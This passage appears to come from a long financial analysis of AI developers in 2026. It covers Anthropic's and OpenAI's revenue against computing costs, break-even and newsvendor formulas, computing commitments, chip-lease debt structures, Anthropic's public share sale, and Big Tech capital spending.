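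OpenAI's stall is stronger evidence of a wider slowdown because Anthropic's growth has also slowed since July, even though the two companies sell different mixes of products and had different problems. The stall would be weaker evidence if OpenAI's customers had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate for the end of October is too early to show whether they did. Its fourth-quarter results will be the first good evidence of whether customers gave Anthropic the money OpenAI expected or didn't spend it.

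## When revenue covers the cost of computing

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered 97 percent of Anthropic's operating costs but slightly less than half of OpenAI's. Investors and lenders have to cover the rest, so a company's need for outside capital depends on the size of that gap and on whether its costs or its revenue are growing faster. If revenue stopped growing today, Anthropic could probably still pay for the computing it has ordered through 2030, while OpenAI would be about $500 billion short.

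### What the money buys

The table splits operating costs into research computing, computing for users, staff, and other costs, such as marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell the models. The Anthropic column is calculated from prospectus figures reported by Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI.

| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
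|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and internal use | 35% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for users | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 47% with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic now takes in far more from customers than it spends serving them. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it kept 85 cents of each dollar, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. A year earlier, it kept 12 cents, or 2 cents after those fees and marketing.

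Most of the remaining money went into research. Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion in those six months and spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for research and internal use. Without that spending it would have made a profit of about $5 billion, but the profit would not have lasted, because customers quickly move to better models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this pattern with made-up numbers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026). A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

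In this example, a dollar spent on training returns three dollars a year later. The company would break even if its training costs tripled each year, and make a profit if they grew more slowly. So if all the companies had to slow down together, they might become more profitable, but a company that slowed down alone would probably lose its customers to the others.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a company has yearly costs C and revenue R, and that these multiply each year by c and r. After t years its costs are C × c^t and its revenue is R × r^t. They are equal when (r/c)^t = C/R, which gives

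t = ln(C/R) / ln(r/c).

A company whose costs are twice its revenue will break even in 1.7 years if revenue's annual growth factor is 1.5 times that of costs (r/c = 1.5), but in 7.3 years if r/c is only 1.1. If costs exceed revenue and grow at least as fast, the company never breaks even. If revenue exceeds costs but costs are growing faster, the same formula gives the time until the profit ends.

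The outside capital that the company needs before it breaks even is the sum of its losses until then:

C × (c^t − 1)/ln(c) − R × (r^t − 1)/ln(r).

Anthropic's recent history is a good test of the formula for t. In the first half of 2025, its computing cost 201 percent of its revenue. Over the following year, revenue grew 14-fold and computing costs grew 3.8-fold. With those figures, the formula predicts that revenue would catch up with computing costs in ln(2.01)/ln(14/3.8), or about half a year, which would be October 2025. Revenue caught up around New Year instead, because its growth slowed in late 2025 before surging in early 2026. A forecaster would have been less accurate, since nobody knew those growth factors in advance.

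### Anthropic's brief profit

The quarterly figures below come from Sacra, Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Some were calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Computing cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | 251% |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | 176% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | 148% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | 145% |
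| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 58% |

A company's revenue per dollar of computing is the share of its computing that serves customers, multiplied by the revenue from each dollar of that share. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's share serving customers fell from 44 to 27 percent as it used a larger share for research, but the revenue from each dollar of computing that served customers rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. That increase more than offset the smaller share, so Anthropic's finances improved.

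That can't happen again on the same scale. Another sixfold rise would reduce the cost of serving customers to only 2.4 percent of revenue. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) calls even margins in the mid-90s "quite crazy". Once margins stop rising, revenue can grow faster than spending on computing only if a larger share of computing goes to serving customers, which leaves less for research.

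Amodei had said that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because it buys its computing in advance. When demand is higher than expected, the company shifts computing from research to serving customers and earns more revenue at almost no extra cost. Anthropic's first operating profit, in the second quarter of 2026, fits this description. Its revenue grew 144 percent in three months, much faster than it could add computing.

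Anthropic's computing costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter from the previous quarter, partly because it rented short-term computing to catch up with demand. Revenue rose only 47 percent, and the company no longer made an operating profit. It expects to use more short-term computing in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought Anthropic might be profitable for another quarter or two and then lose money again, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

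The longer trend is similar. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that computing spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic had spent only $433 million in 2023.

Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs in that quarter. If those costs keep quadrupling each year and revenue triples each year, costs will equal revenue in ln(1.72)/ln(4/3), or 1.9 years, in mid-2028. If revenue grows only 2.4-fold a year, its pace between July and October, that will happen in about 1.1 years, in September 2027. Anthropic would presumably order less computing before then. To keep quadrupling its computing spending for much longer, it would need faster revenue growth or a lot more money from investors.

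### How long OpenAI will need outside money

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $20.9 billion. Companies usually leave some costs, such as pay in shares, out of adjusted figures. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion in the same quarter.

The table starts from OpenAI's third-quarter figures multiplied by four, which gives yearly revenue of $40 billion and costs of about $84 billion. It uses the adjusted loss as the amount OpenAI needs from investors, lenders or its savings, although the cash OpenAI uses may differ.

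| Revenue growth factor | Cost growth factor | Years to break-even | Total losses until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 | $34 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | $73 billion |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | $93 billion |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3.3 | $213 billion |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | $560 billion |
| 2 | 2 | Never | $440 billion in three years |
| 3 | 3 | Never | $1 trillion in three years |

OpenAI's reserve of more than $130 billion would cover the losses in the top three rows. Slowing cost growth would reduce OpenAI's losses more than speeding up sales growth would. The company would need $93 billion if revenue doubled each year while costs grew 1.5-fold, but six times as much if revenue tripled while costs grew 2.5-fold.

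Which row is most realistic depends on the period used to measure growth. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 percent and its costs by about 24 percent. If both kept up that pace, the company would break even in about a year. But its annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months. Over a full year, its revenue almost tripled, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's computing spending is growing about as fast, and at those rates the company would never break even.

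OpenAI's quarterly loss grew by $0.8 billion over the summer but fell from 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent. A loss in dollars can keep growing for some time after revenue starts to catch up with costs, so the larger loss doesn't mean OpenAI was moving away from break-even. If revenue tripled and costs doubled each year, OpenAI's yearly loss would rise from $44 billion to about $50 billion over eight months before it started to fall.

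### Ordering computing before the demand is known

Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, because data centers take a year or more to build. It therefore has to guess customer demand that far ahead. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that tiny changes in monthly or weekly growth lead to very different outcomes (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, 2026). A company that grows 10 percent a month is 9.8 times as large after two years, while one that grows 12 percent is 15.2 times as large.

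Suppose a company with $40 billion in revenue expects that revenue to triple each year. It orders computing worth 60 percent of its expected revenue, and its other costs are 30 percent of its actual revenue. Now suppose revenue only doubles each year.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1, planned | Year 1, actual | Year 2, planned | Year 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 120 | 80 | 360 | 160 |
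| Computing ordered | 72 | 72 | 216 | 216 |
| Other costs | 36 | 24 | 108 | 48 |
| Profit or loss | 12 | −16 | 36 | −104 |

The company expected a profit of $48 billion over the two years but loses $120 billion. If it could cancel a fifth of its order for the second year, it would still lose $77 billion. But if its revenue doubled again in the third year, to $320 billion, and it bought no more computing than in the second, it would make a profit of $8 billion. So the company survives if investors cover its losses over the first two years and it stops expanding its computing for a year.

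Amodei gave a more extreme warning in early 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year. But he said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then came to only $800 billion, or if the growth came a year late. Anthropic had therefore ordered less computing than a tenfold rise would require. He also had the impression that some competitors had not done the calculation.

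In 2026, though, revenue did grow about tenfold, and Anthropic ran short of computing because it had ordered too little. Amodei said that demand early in the year had grown about eight times as fast as the company planned, according to AI Productivity. According to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), he was still warning in November that Anthropic could overburden its finances by buying too much.

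Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. If a company loses u dollars of profit for each dollar of computing it lacks, and o dollars for each dollar it can't use, it should order enough to meet demand with probability

u / (u + o).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.84 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for customers. After paying for the computing, partner fees and marketing, it had about $4.50 left. With u = 4.5 and o = 1, Anthropic should order enough computing to meet demand in about 82 percent of cases, so it should usually have some to spare.

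Two things make the best order smaller. If a company can rent extra computing at short notice for twice the normal price, each dollar's worth it failed to order costs it only one extra dollar, so it should order enough to meet demand in only half of cases. A large enough loss can also put a company out of business, which the formula ignores because it treats every lost dollar as equally bad. But a company can use spare computing for research, so it does not lose the full cost, which is a reason to order more.

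### What the companies have promised to pay

After Amodei's warning, Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the amended prospectus. Including leases, the total rose from about $895 billion to $900.9 billion in a later version of the prospectus, according to Mint (2026). About half of that is due by the end of 2030.

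Other published totals are lower, partly because they are older. In late September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) described a confidential draft with at least $518 billion of spending. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) put the figure in a later draft at more than $600 billion.

The totals also count different things. Anthropic's first public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Fortune added $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 and got $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware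 combined minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates and got $782 billion to $807 billion.

Anthropic's own total excludes two deals that the Tom's Hardware sum includes, because neither has a fixed price. One is the reserved capacity, which uses Google's chips, and the other is for more than $20 billion of equipment from the chipmaker AMD. Without them, the Tom's Hardware sum falls to about $637 billion, so at least $250 billion of Anthropic's total must come from larger or newer contracts, or from ones that the first public prospectus did not describe.

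Reuters found that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of the $518 billion or had to pay it regardless of use. For example, Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon more than $100 billion each even if it leaves their computers idle. The main exception is a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, so ending it would save Anthropic almost as much as it was spending on all its computing in the third quarter.

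The table below shows whether Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for their commitments through 2030 if their revenue stopped growing. It assumes that non-computing costs, excluding Anthropic's donation-matching charges, stay at their third-quarter level, and that they make up 30 percent of OpenAI's total costs. It also assumes that OpenAI must still pay all of the $750 billion it has committed to through 2030.

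| Billions of dollars, October 2026 to December 2030 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at the latest annualized rate | 344 | 213 |
| Costs other than computing | −98 | −106 |
| Money on hand | 200 | 130 |
| Available for computing | 446 | 237 |
| Computing commitments | 448 | 750 |
| Shortfall | 2 | 513 |

Anthropic would just about be able to pay its bills. It would end 2030 with no money and roughly $450 billion still to pay, not counting the deals without a fixed price. Its revenue could also fall, since most of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Even so, a company that can pay its bills for four years without growing is far from the bankruptcy that Amodei described.

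OpenAI depends much more on growth. Its investors have recently become more worried about its finances, according to Hindustan Times, but the company says its $130 billion lets it plan for the long term.

### The growth that OpenAI planned for

OpenAI has projected slower revenue growth than in the past. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found that since passing $1 billion, OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Both companies expected slower growth in 2026. OpenAI's growth did slow, with annualized revenue rising about 2.5-fold between the start of the year and the end of November, but Anthropic's rose ninefold in ten months, faster than the company had expected.

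Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* (2025) reports that OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would reach $200 billion in 2030. To get there from about $30 billion in 2026, its revenue would have to grow 1.6-fold a year, about half its past growth factor. Its revenue from 2027 to 2030 would then total about $450 billion, $300 billion less than its computing commitments, before paying any staff.

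OpenAI could cover those commitments from revenue alone only if its revenue grew about 1.9-fold a year and reached roughly $380 billion in 2030, nearly twice what it projected in 2025 for that year. OpenAI must therefore expect more revenue than it did in 2025, or expect investors and lenders to pay a large part of the cost.

OpenAI also plans to spend more on computing. In the spring of 2026 it planned to spend around $600 billion on data centers and chips by 2030, according to GMT8 Press, and its commitments now total about $750 billion. Even that implies much slower growth than in the past. If computing makes up 70 percent of OpenAI's costs, the company was spending on it at a rate of about $59 billion a year in the third quarter. If that spending grew about 1.6-fold a year, it would use up the $750 billion by the end of 2030. If it kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it has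 been, it would total more than $5 trillion over the same period.

So OpenAI has contracts for only about an eighth of the computing it would buy if the trend continued. Anthropic's contracted spending also grows more slowly after the first year. Its contracts require about $70 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, more than three times what it spent on computing in the previous twelve, but then an average of only $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

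This is weak evidence that either company plans to slow down, because companies that book computing 12 to 18 months ahead have little reason to contract now for everything they will want in 2029. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost sixfold in nine months and could grow again. But nobody has yet agreed to pay for most of the computing that forecasters assume when they extend the trend to 2030.

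## Where the capital comes from and how much more there is

Outside investors and lenders will have to pay for much of that computing, at least at first. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta completed or began share sales worth about $515 billion, and lenders agreed to put more than $110 billion into chips and data centers for Anthropic alone. With that much available, a shortage of money probably won't stop the companies' growth in 2027, but it could by about 2029. Investors have a limited amount of new money each year, far less than the world's total wealth, and a slump that hurt the borrowers would also hurt some of the firms that guarantee their loans.

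### Private rounds and suppliers that invest

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a few chosen investors at a negotiated price. The investors can't easily sell those shares until the company goes public. Few can tie up several billion dollars that long, which limits the size of private rounds.

A frontier AI company now has to look widely for money, as OpenAI did in its latest round. The largest investor was likely to be a United Arab Emirates group that included the state-backed fund MGX, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price also contributed, and OpenAI was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors, according to a later NDTV Profit article.

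Chipmakers and cloud companies have an extra reason to invest in AI companies, which spend much of the money on their investors' products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as sales and keeps the shares, so the shares effectively cost it $4 billion. It can therefore accept a higher share price than an investor that sells nothing to the customer. But if the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large buyer.

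Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock market listing. Google and Nvidia promised $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). The shares carry no votes while the suppliers hold them in their original form.

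Suppliers can invest only as much as their other business allows. In the example, the chipmaker still has to find $4 billion to make the chips. Google said in April that it would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion in cash at first and the rest if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). The full $40 billion would be more than a third of the $111 billion Anthropic has agreed to pay for Google's cloud computing. Google's parent company, whose operations generated $174 billion in cash in the year to March 2026, can afford this, but few other suppliers could.

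### Borrowing against chips and rent

A company can borrow without giving up shares, but lenders want steady payments and assets they can seize if the payments stop. A young AI company can offer little of either. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Many cautious funds avoid bonds rated that low.

One way to finance chips is to create a separate company that borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to the AI company. xAI arranged such a deal in October 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025), the new company could borrow up to $12.5 billion for Nvidia chips, which xAI would lease for five years, and the lenders could claim the chips if the payments stopped.

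In a larger deal of this kind, Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, all of it borrowed by other companies.

About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic agreed to lease for five years. The chips will draw more than one gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. A company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, then uses the lease payments to repay its lenders. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, and Blackstone and several global banks joined them.

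The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt therefore grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

Broadcom, which develops the TPUs with Google, guarantees most of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different rights to repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
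|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that the guarantee explains only part of the difference, since the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

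The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which provides the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, has $3.2 billion of this debt. Its developer, TeraWulf, has committed to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack will rent them for at least ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75 percent, probably because construction could run late and Google's guarantee has limits.

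Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Lenders had arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and some had lent without Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic had needed far less than $50 billion of its own money.

### Who loses if AI revenue disappoints

If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips while AI XPV Platform still owed all $34.5 billion, the losses would depend on how much the used racks sold for.

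| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 lenders lose | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $15 billion | Nothing | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $1 billion | $29 billion | $4.5 billion |

In the last row, the A1 and A2 lenders get back less than they are owed because Broadcom's payments are reportedly capped at $29 billion. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic's payments gradually reduce the debt.

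The B lenders would recover nothing unless the racks sold for more than $30 billion, which is unlikely for used chips. Their interest rate therefore gives a rough idea of how risky lenders think Anthropic is. If a safe bond pays 4.5 percent and the B lenders lose everything in a default, 8.5 percent compensates them for a yearly default risk of

1 − 1.045/1.085 ≈ 3.7 percent.

They probably think the true risk is lower, because lenders usually want some extra return for taking a risk at all.

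The guarantees are weakest in the case that matters most, where demand for AI collapses and Anthropic fails as a result. Few other companies would then want Anthropic's chips, so the racks would sell for little and Broadcom would owe the most. Broadcom's own chip sales would probably be falling too.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Anthropic has a 4 percent chance of defaulting in a year and Broadcom has a 1 percent chance of being unable to pay. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.04 percent. But if Broadcom were unable to pay in a quarter of the cases where Anthropic defaulted, the chance would be 1 percent, or 25 times as high.

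Google has the same conflict, since it invests in Anthropic, supplies its chips and guarantees its data centers. But Google could easily absorb the loss, because the whole $15.2 billion of data center debt equals about a month of Alphabet's operating cash flow.

Broadcom is a bigger concern because it is taking on more of these obligations. In October 2026 Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide another $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom promised the lenders some protection if the equipment lost value but did not disclose how much. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would make Broadcom riskier.

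Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing this way by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, buying the chips would require up to $690 billion of debt, and the same level of guarantee would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion. Broadcom almost certainly can't guarantee that much, so either more companies will have to give guarantees or lenders will have to accept more of the risk, probably at interest rates closer to 8.5 percent than 5.75 percent.

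Events so far support Epoch AI's conclusion. The $63 billion deal was nearly twice as large as the first and came while AI shares were falling. But the two chip deals and the data centers together cover only about an eighth of what Anthropic has committed to pay for purchases and leases. Lenders also have almost no experience with large AI companies that stop paying.

Even very profitable companies borrow through separate companies. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a company to build Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. The new company sold $27 billion of bonds at 6.58 percent interest, while comparable Meta bonds yielded 5.5 percent, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. The higher rate adds about $290 million a year in interest. In return, Meta kept the debt off its balance sheet and can leave its lease on the data center every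 four years.

*How Tech's biggest companies are offloading the risks of the AI boom* (Weise and Tan, 2025) reports that Meta could walk away from a data center financed with bonds as early as 2033. But Meta has promised to make up the difference if selling the data center would not raise enough to repay the bondholders. Meta therefore still bears much of the risk that AI demand will disappoint, which an investor who looked only at its reported debt would miss. Insurers and pension funds own some of the bonds and would lose money if Meta couldn't keep its promise.

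### Selling shares to the public

A stock market listing lets a company raise money from almost anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $79.4 billion by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The $81.3 billion in the headline also includes about $2 billion from 24 million shares that its seven co-founders sold. The new shares and the suppliers' $26 billion together brought Anthropic about $105 billion before fees. The banks that ran the sale also had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

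Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, meaning they own a smaller fraction of the company. If investors pay M for new shares in a company worth V, including the new money, they get a fraction M/V of it. Founders selling their own shares causes no dilution because the total number of shares stays the same.

The percentage sold depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the sale, worth $1.1 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The fully diluted count, which adds employees' options and shares reserved for future awards, is about 18.1 billion, worth $1.5 trillion. By that count, the $79.4 billion bought 5.3 percent of the company. At half the valuation, the same money would have bought 10.6 percent.

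The table compares recent sales of new shares. The figure for Alphabet comes from IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett's Successor Bets £7.4B on Google* (2026), and the other percentages are calculated from the valuations.

| Sale in 2026 | New money | Valuation | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
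| Alphabet, announced in June | $80 billion | $4.5 trillion | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, November, including suppliers | $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7.0% |
| OpenAI, autumn | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1.2% |

Alphabet was worth three times as much as Anthropic was in the autumn, so it sold about a third as large a stake for each dollar it raised. A high valuation lets a company raise capital quickly while giving up less ownership. But for capital to keep tripling, the valuation has to keep rising too.

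After its listing, Anthropic had raised about $247 billion in total. To triple that within a year, it would need another $493 billion, which would mean selling a third of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. To triple its capital again the next year, it would need about $1.5 trillion, so if its valuation had not risen, it would have to sell the whole company. If its valuation also tripled each year, it could sell a third of itself annually, but after three years today's shareholders would own only 30 percent.

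### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Anthropic raised its money in a poor market. By the time its shares started trading, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Investors worried that AI companies were spending too much and might never earn the money back.

Estimates of Anthropic's value changed a great deal in those weeks. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that people had talked of $2 trillion some months earlier, and that some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion when the market was at its lowest. To sell $79.4 billion of shares, existing shareholders would give up 4 percent of the company at the higher value and 7.2 percent at the lower one. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion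 at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale. This probably overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Some also offered to pass on part of their allocation to others before trading began.

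OpenAI did worse. Besides cutting its fundraising target, it lowered its proposed valuation to $1.25 trillion, and some investors reduced their commitments. Investors had become less willing to pay for faster growth, but they still had faith in OpenAI, since even the lower valuation was 47 percent above the one in March.

Anthropic's approaching listing also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, according to NDTV Profit. This is evidence that the two were competing for limited money. If so, one successful sale is a poor guide to how much the whole industry could raise at once. A fall in the market can also hurt one company more than another, because investors with less to spend can still back the company they prefer.

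### How much Google and Meta can pay from profits

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, and the cloud companies that rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic now spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate on data centers and equipment.

The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their spending plans for the full year rose sharply between January and July, then barely changed.

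| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These figures include some spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies don't consistently report how much of the total is for AI.

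A company pays for such spending first from operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before it invests. What remains after capital expenditure is free cash flow. For these four companies, free cash flow fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). Their capital expenditure that quarter was about $165 billion, or about 96 percent of their operating cash flow. The investment bank Jefferies expected their free cash flow to turn negative in the third quarter.

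For the first time in over a decade, more cash went out of Meta than came in, by $2.1 billion. Meta (2026) reported $97 billion of operating cash flow for the first three quarters. That is a yearly rate of about $129 billion, less than the $135 billion to $145 billion it planned to invest in 2026.

Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion from investors, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). It has priced $37.5 billion of that and plans to sell up to $60 billion of shares gradually in 2027. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion. In June, Alphabet increased its own share sale to $84.75 billion, though it planned to use about $30 billion of that for taxes on employees' shares.

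Both companies can also borrow heavily. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors offered $125 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom With Its Record-Breaking Bond Sale*. Meta's shares fell as much as 14 percent that day. Lenders can keep lending for some time after shareholders become nervous, because they only need Meta to repay them, while shareholders need the investment to make a profit.

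The gap between spending and cash flow will probably widen. Analysts forecast that between 2025 and 2027, yearly capital expenditure at the same four companies and Oracle will rise by $534 billion and operating cash flow by only $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra investment for each extra dollar of cash (Khaleej Times, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, 2026).

Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported another estimate that put the shortfall at $600 billion through 2028, with the four largest companies investing $1.8 trillion. That spending figure looks too low, because the companies' own plans for 2026 come to about $730 billion and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion of hyperscaler spending in 2027. Those two years alone would account for nearly all of the $1.8 trillion.

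Oracle, for example, has invested well beyond its cash flow and could still raise money, but at a growing cost to its shareholders. In the year to May 2026, its capital expenditure was 174 percent of its operating cash flow. By July its shares had fallen 36 percent since the start of the year, and it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from investors and lenders.

Alphabet and Meta are much richer than Oracle and could reduce their investment if they had to. Until they do, they will compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for outside money.

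### Total wealth and the new money in a year

The US stock market is worth about $62 trillion, but that is the number of existing shares multiplied by their latest prices, not money available to buy new ones. An investor can sell Apple shares to buy Anthropic's, but someone else has to find the money to buy the Apple shares. So investors as a group have to fund new shares mainly from savings, borrowing or cash that companies pay out.

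New US listings raise far less each year than the US stock market is worth. In a typical year they raise less than $50 billion in total, as Freedom Bunker notes. SpaceX and Anthropic raised more than three times that in two listings. In 2026, Anthropic sold about $170 billion in shares, OpenAI $137 billion, SpaceX $86 billion, Alphabet $85 billion and Meta $37.5 billion. The total of about $515 billion is ten times what listings usually raise, but less than 1 percent of the value of the US stock market.

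Some of that money is conditional, and some came from suppliers that will get it back as sales. For companies to keep doubling their capital each year, the total would have to reach about $1 trillion in 2027 and $2 trillion in 2028.

Large technology companies used to give investors cash by buying back their own shares, and investors could put that cash into other companies. If Alphabet and Meta sell more shares than they buy back, investors lose that source of cash while more new shares go on sale.

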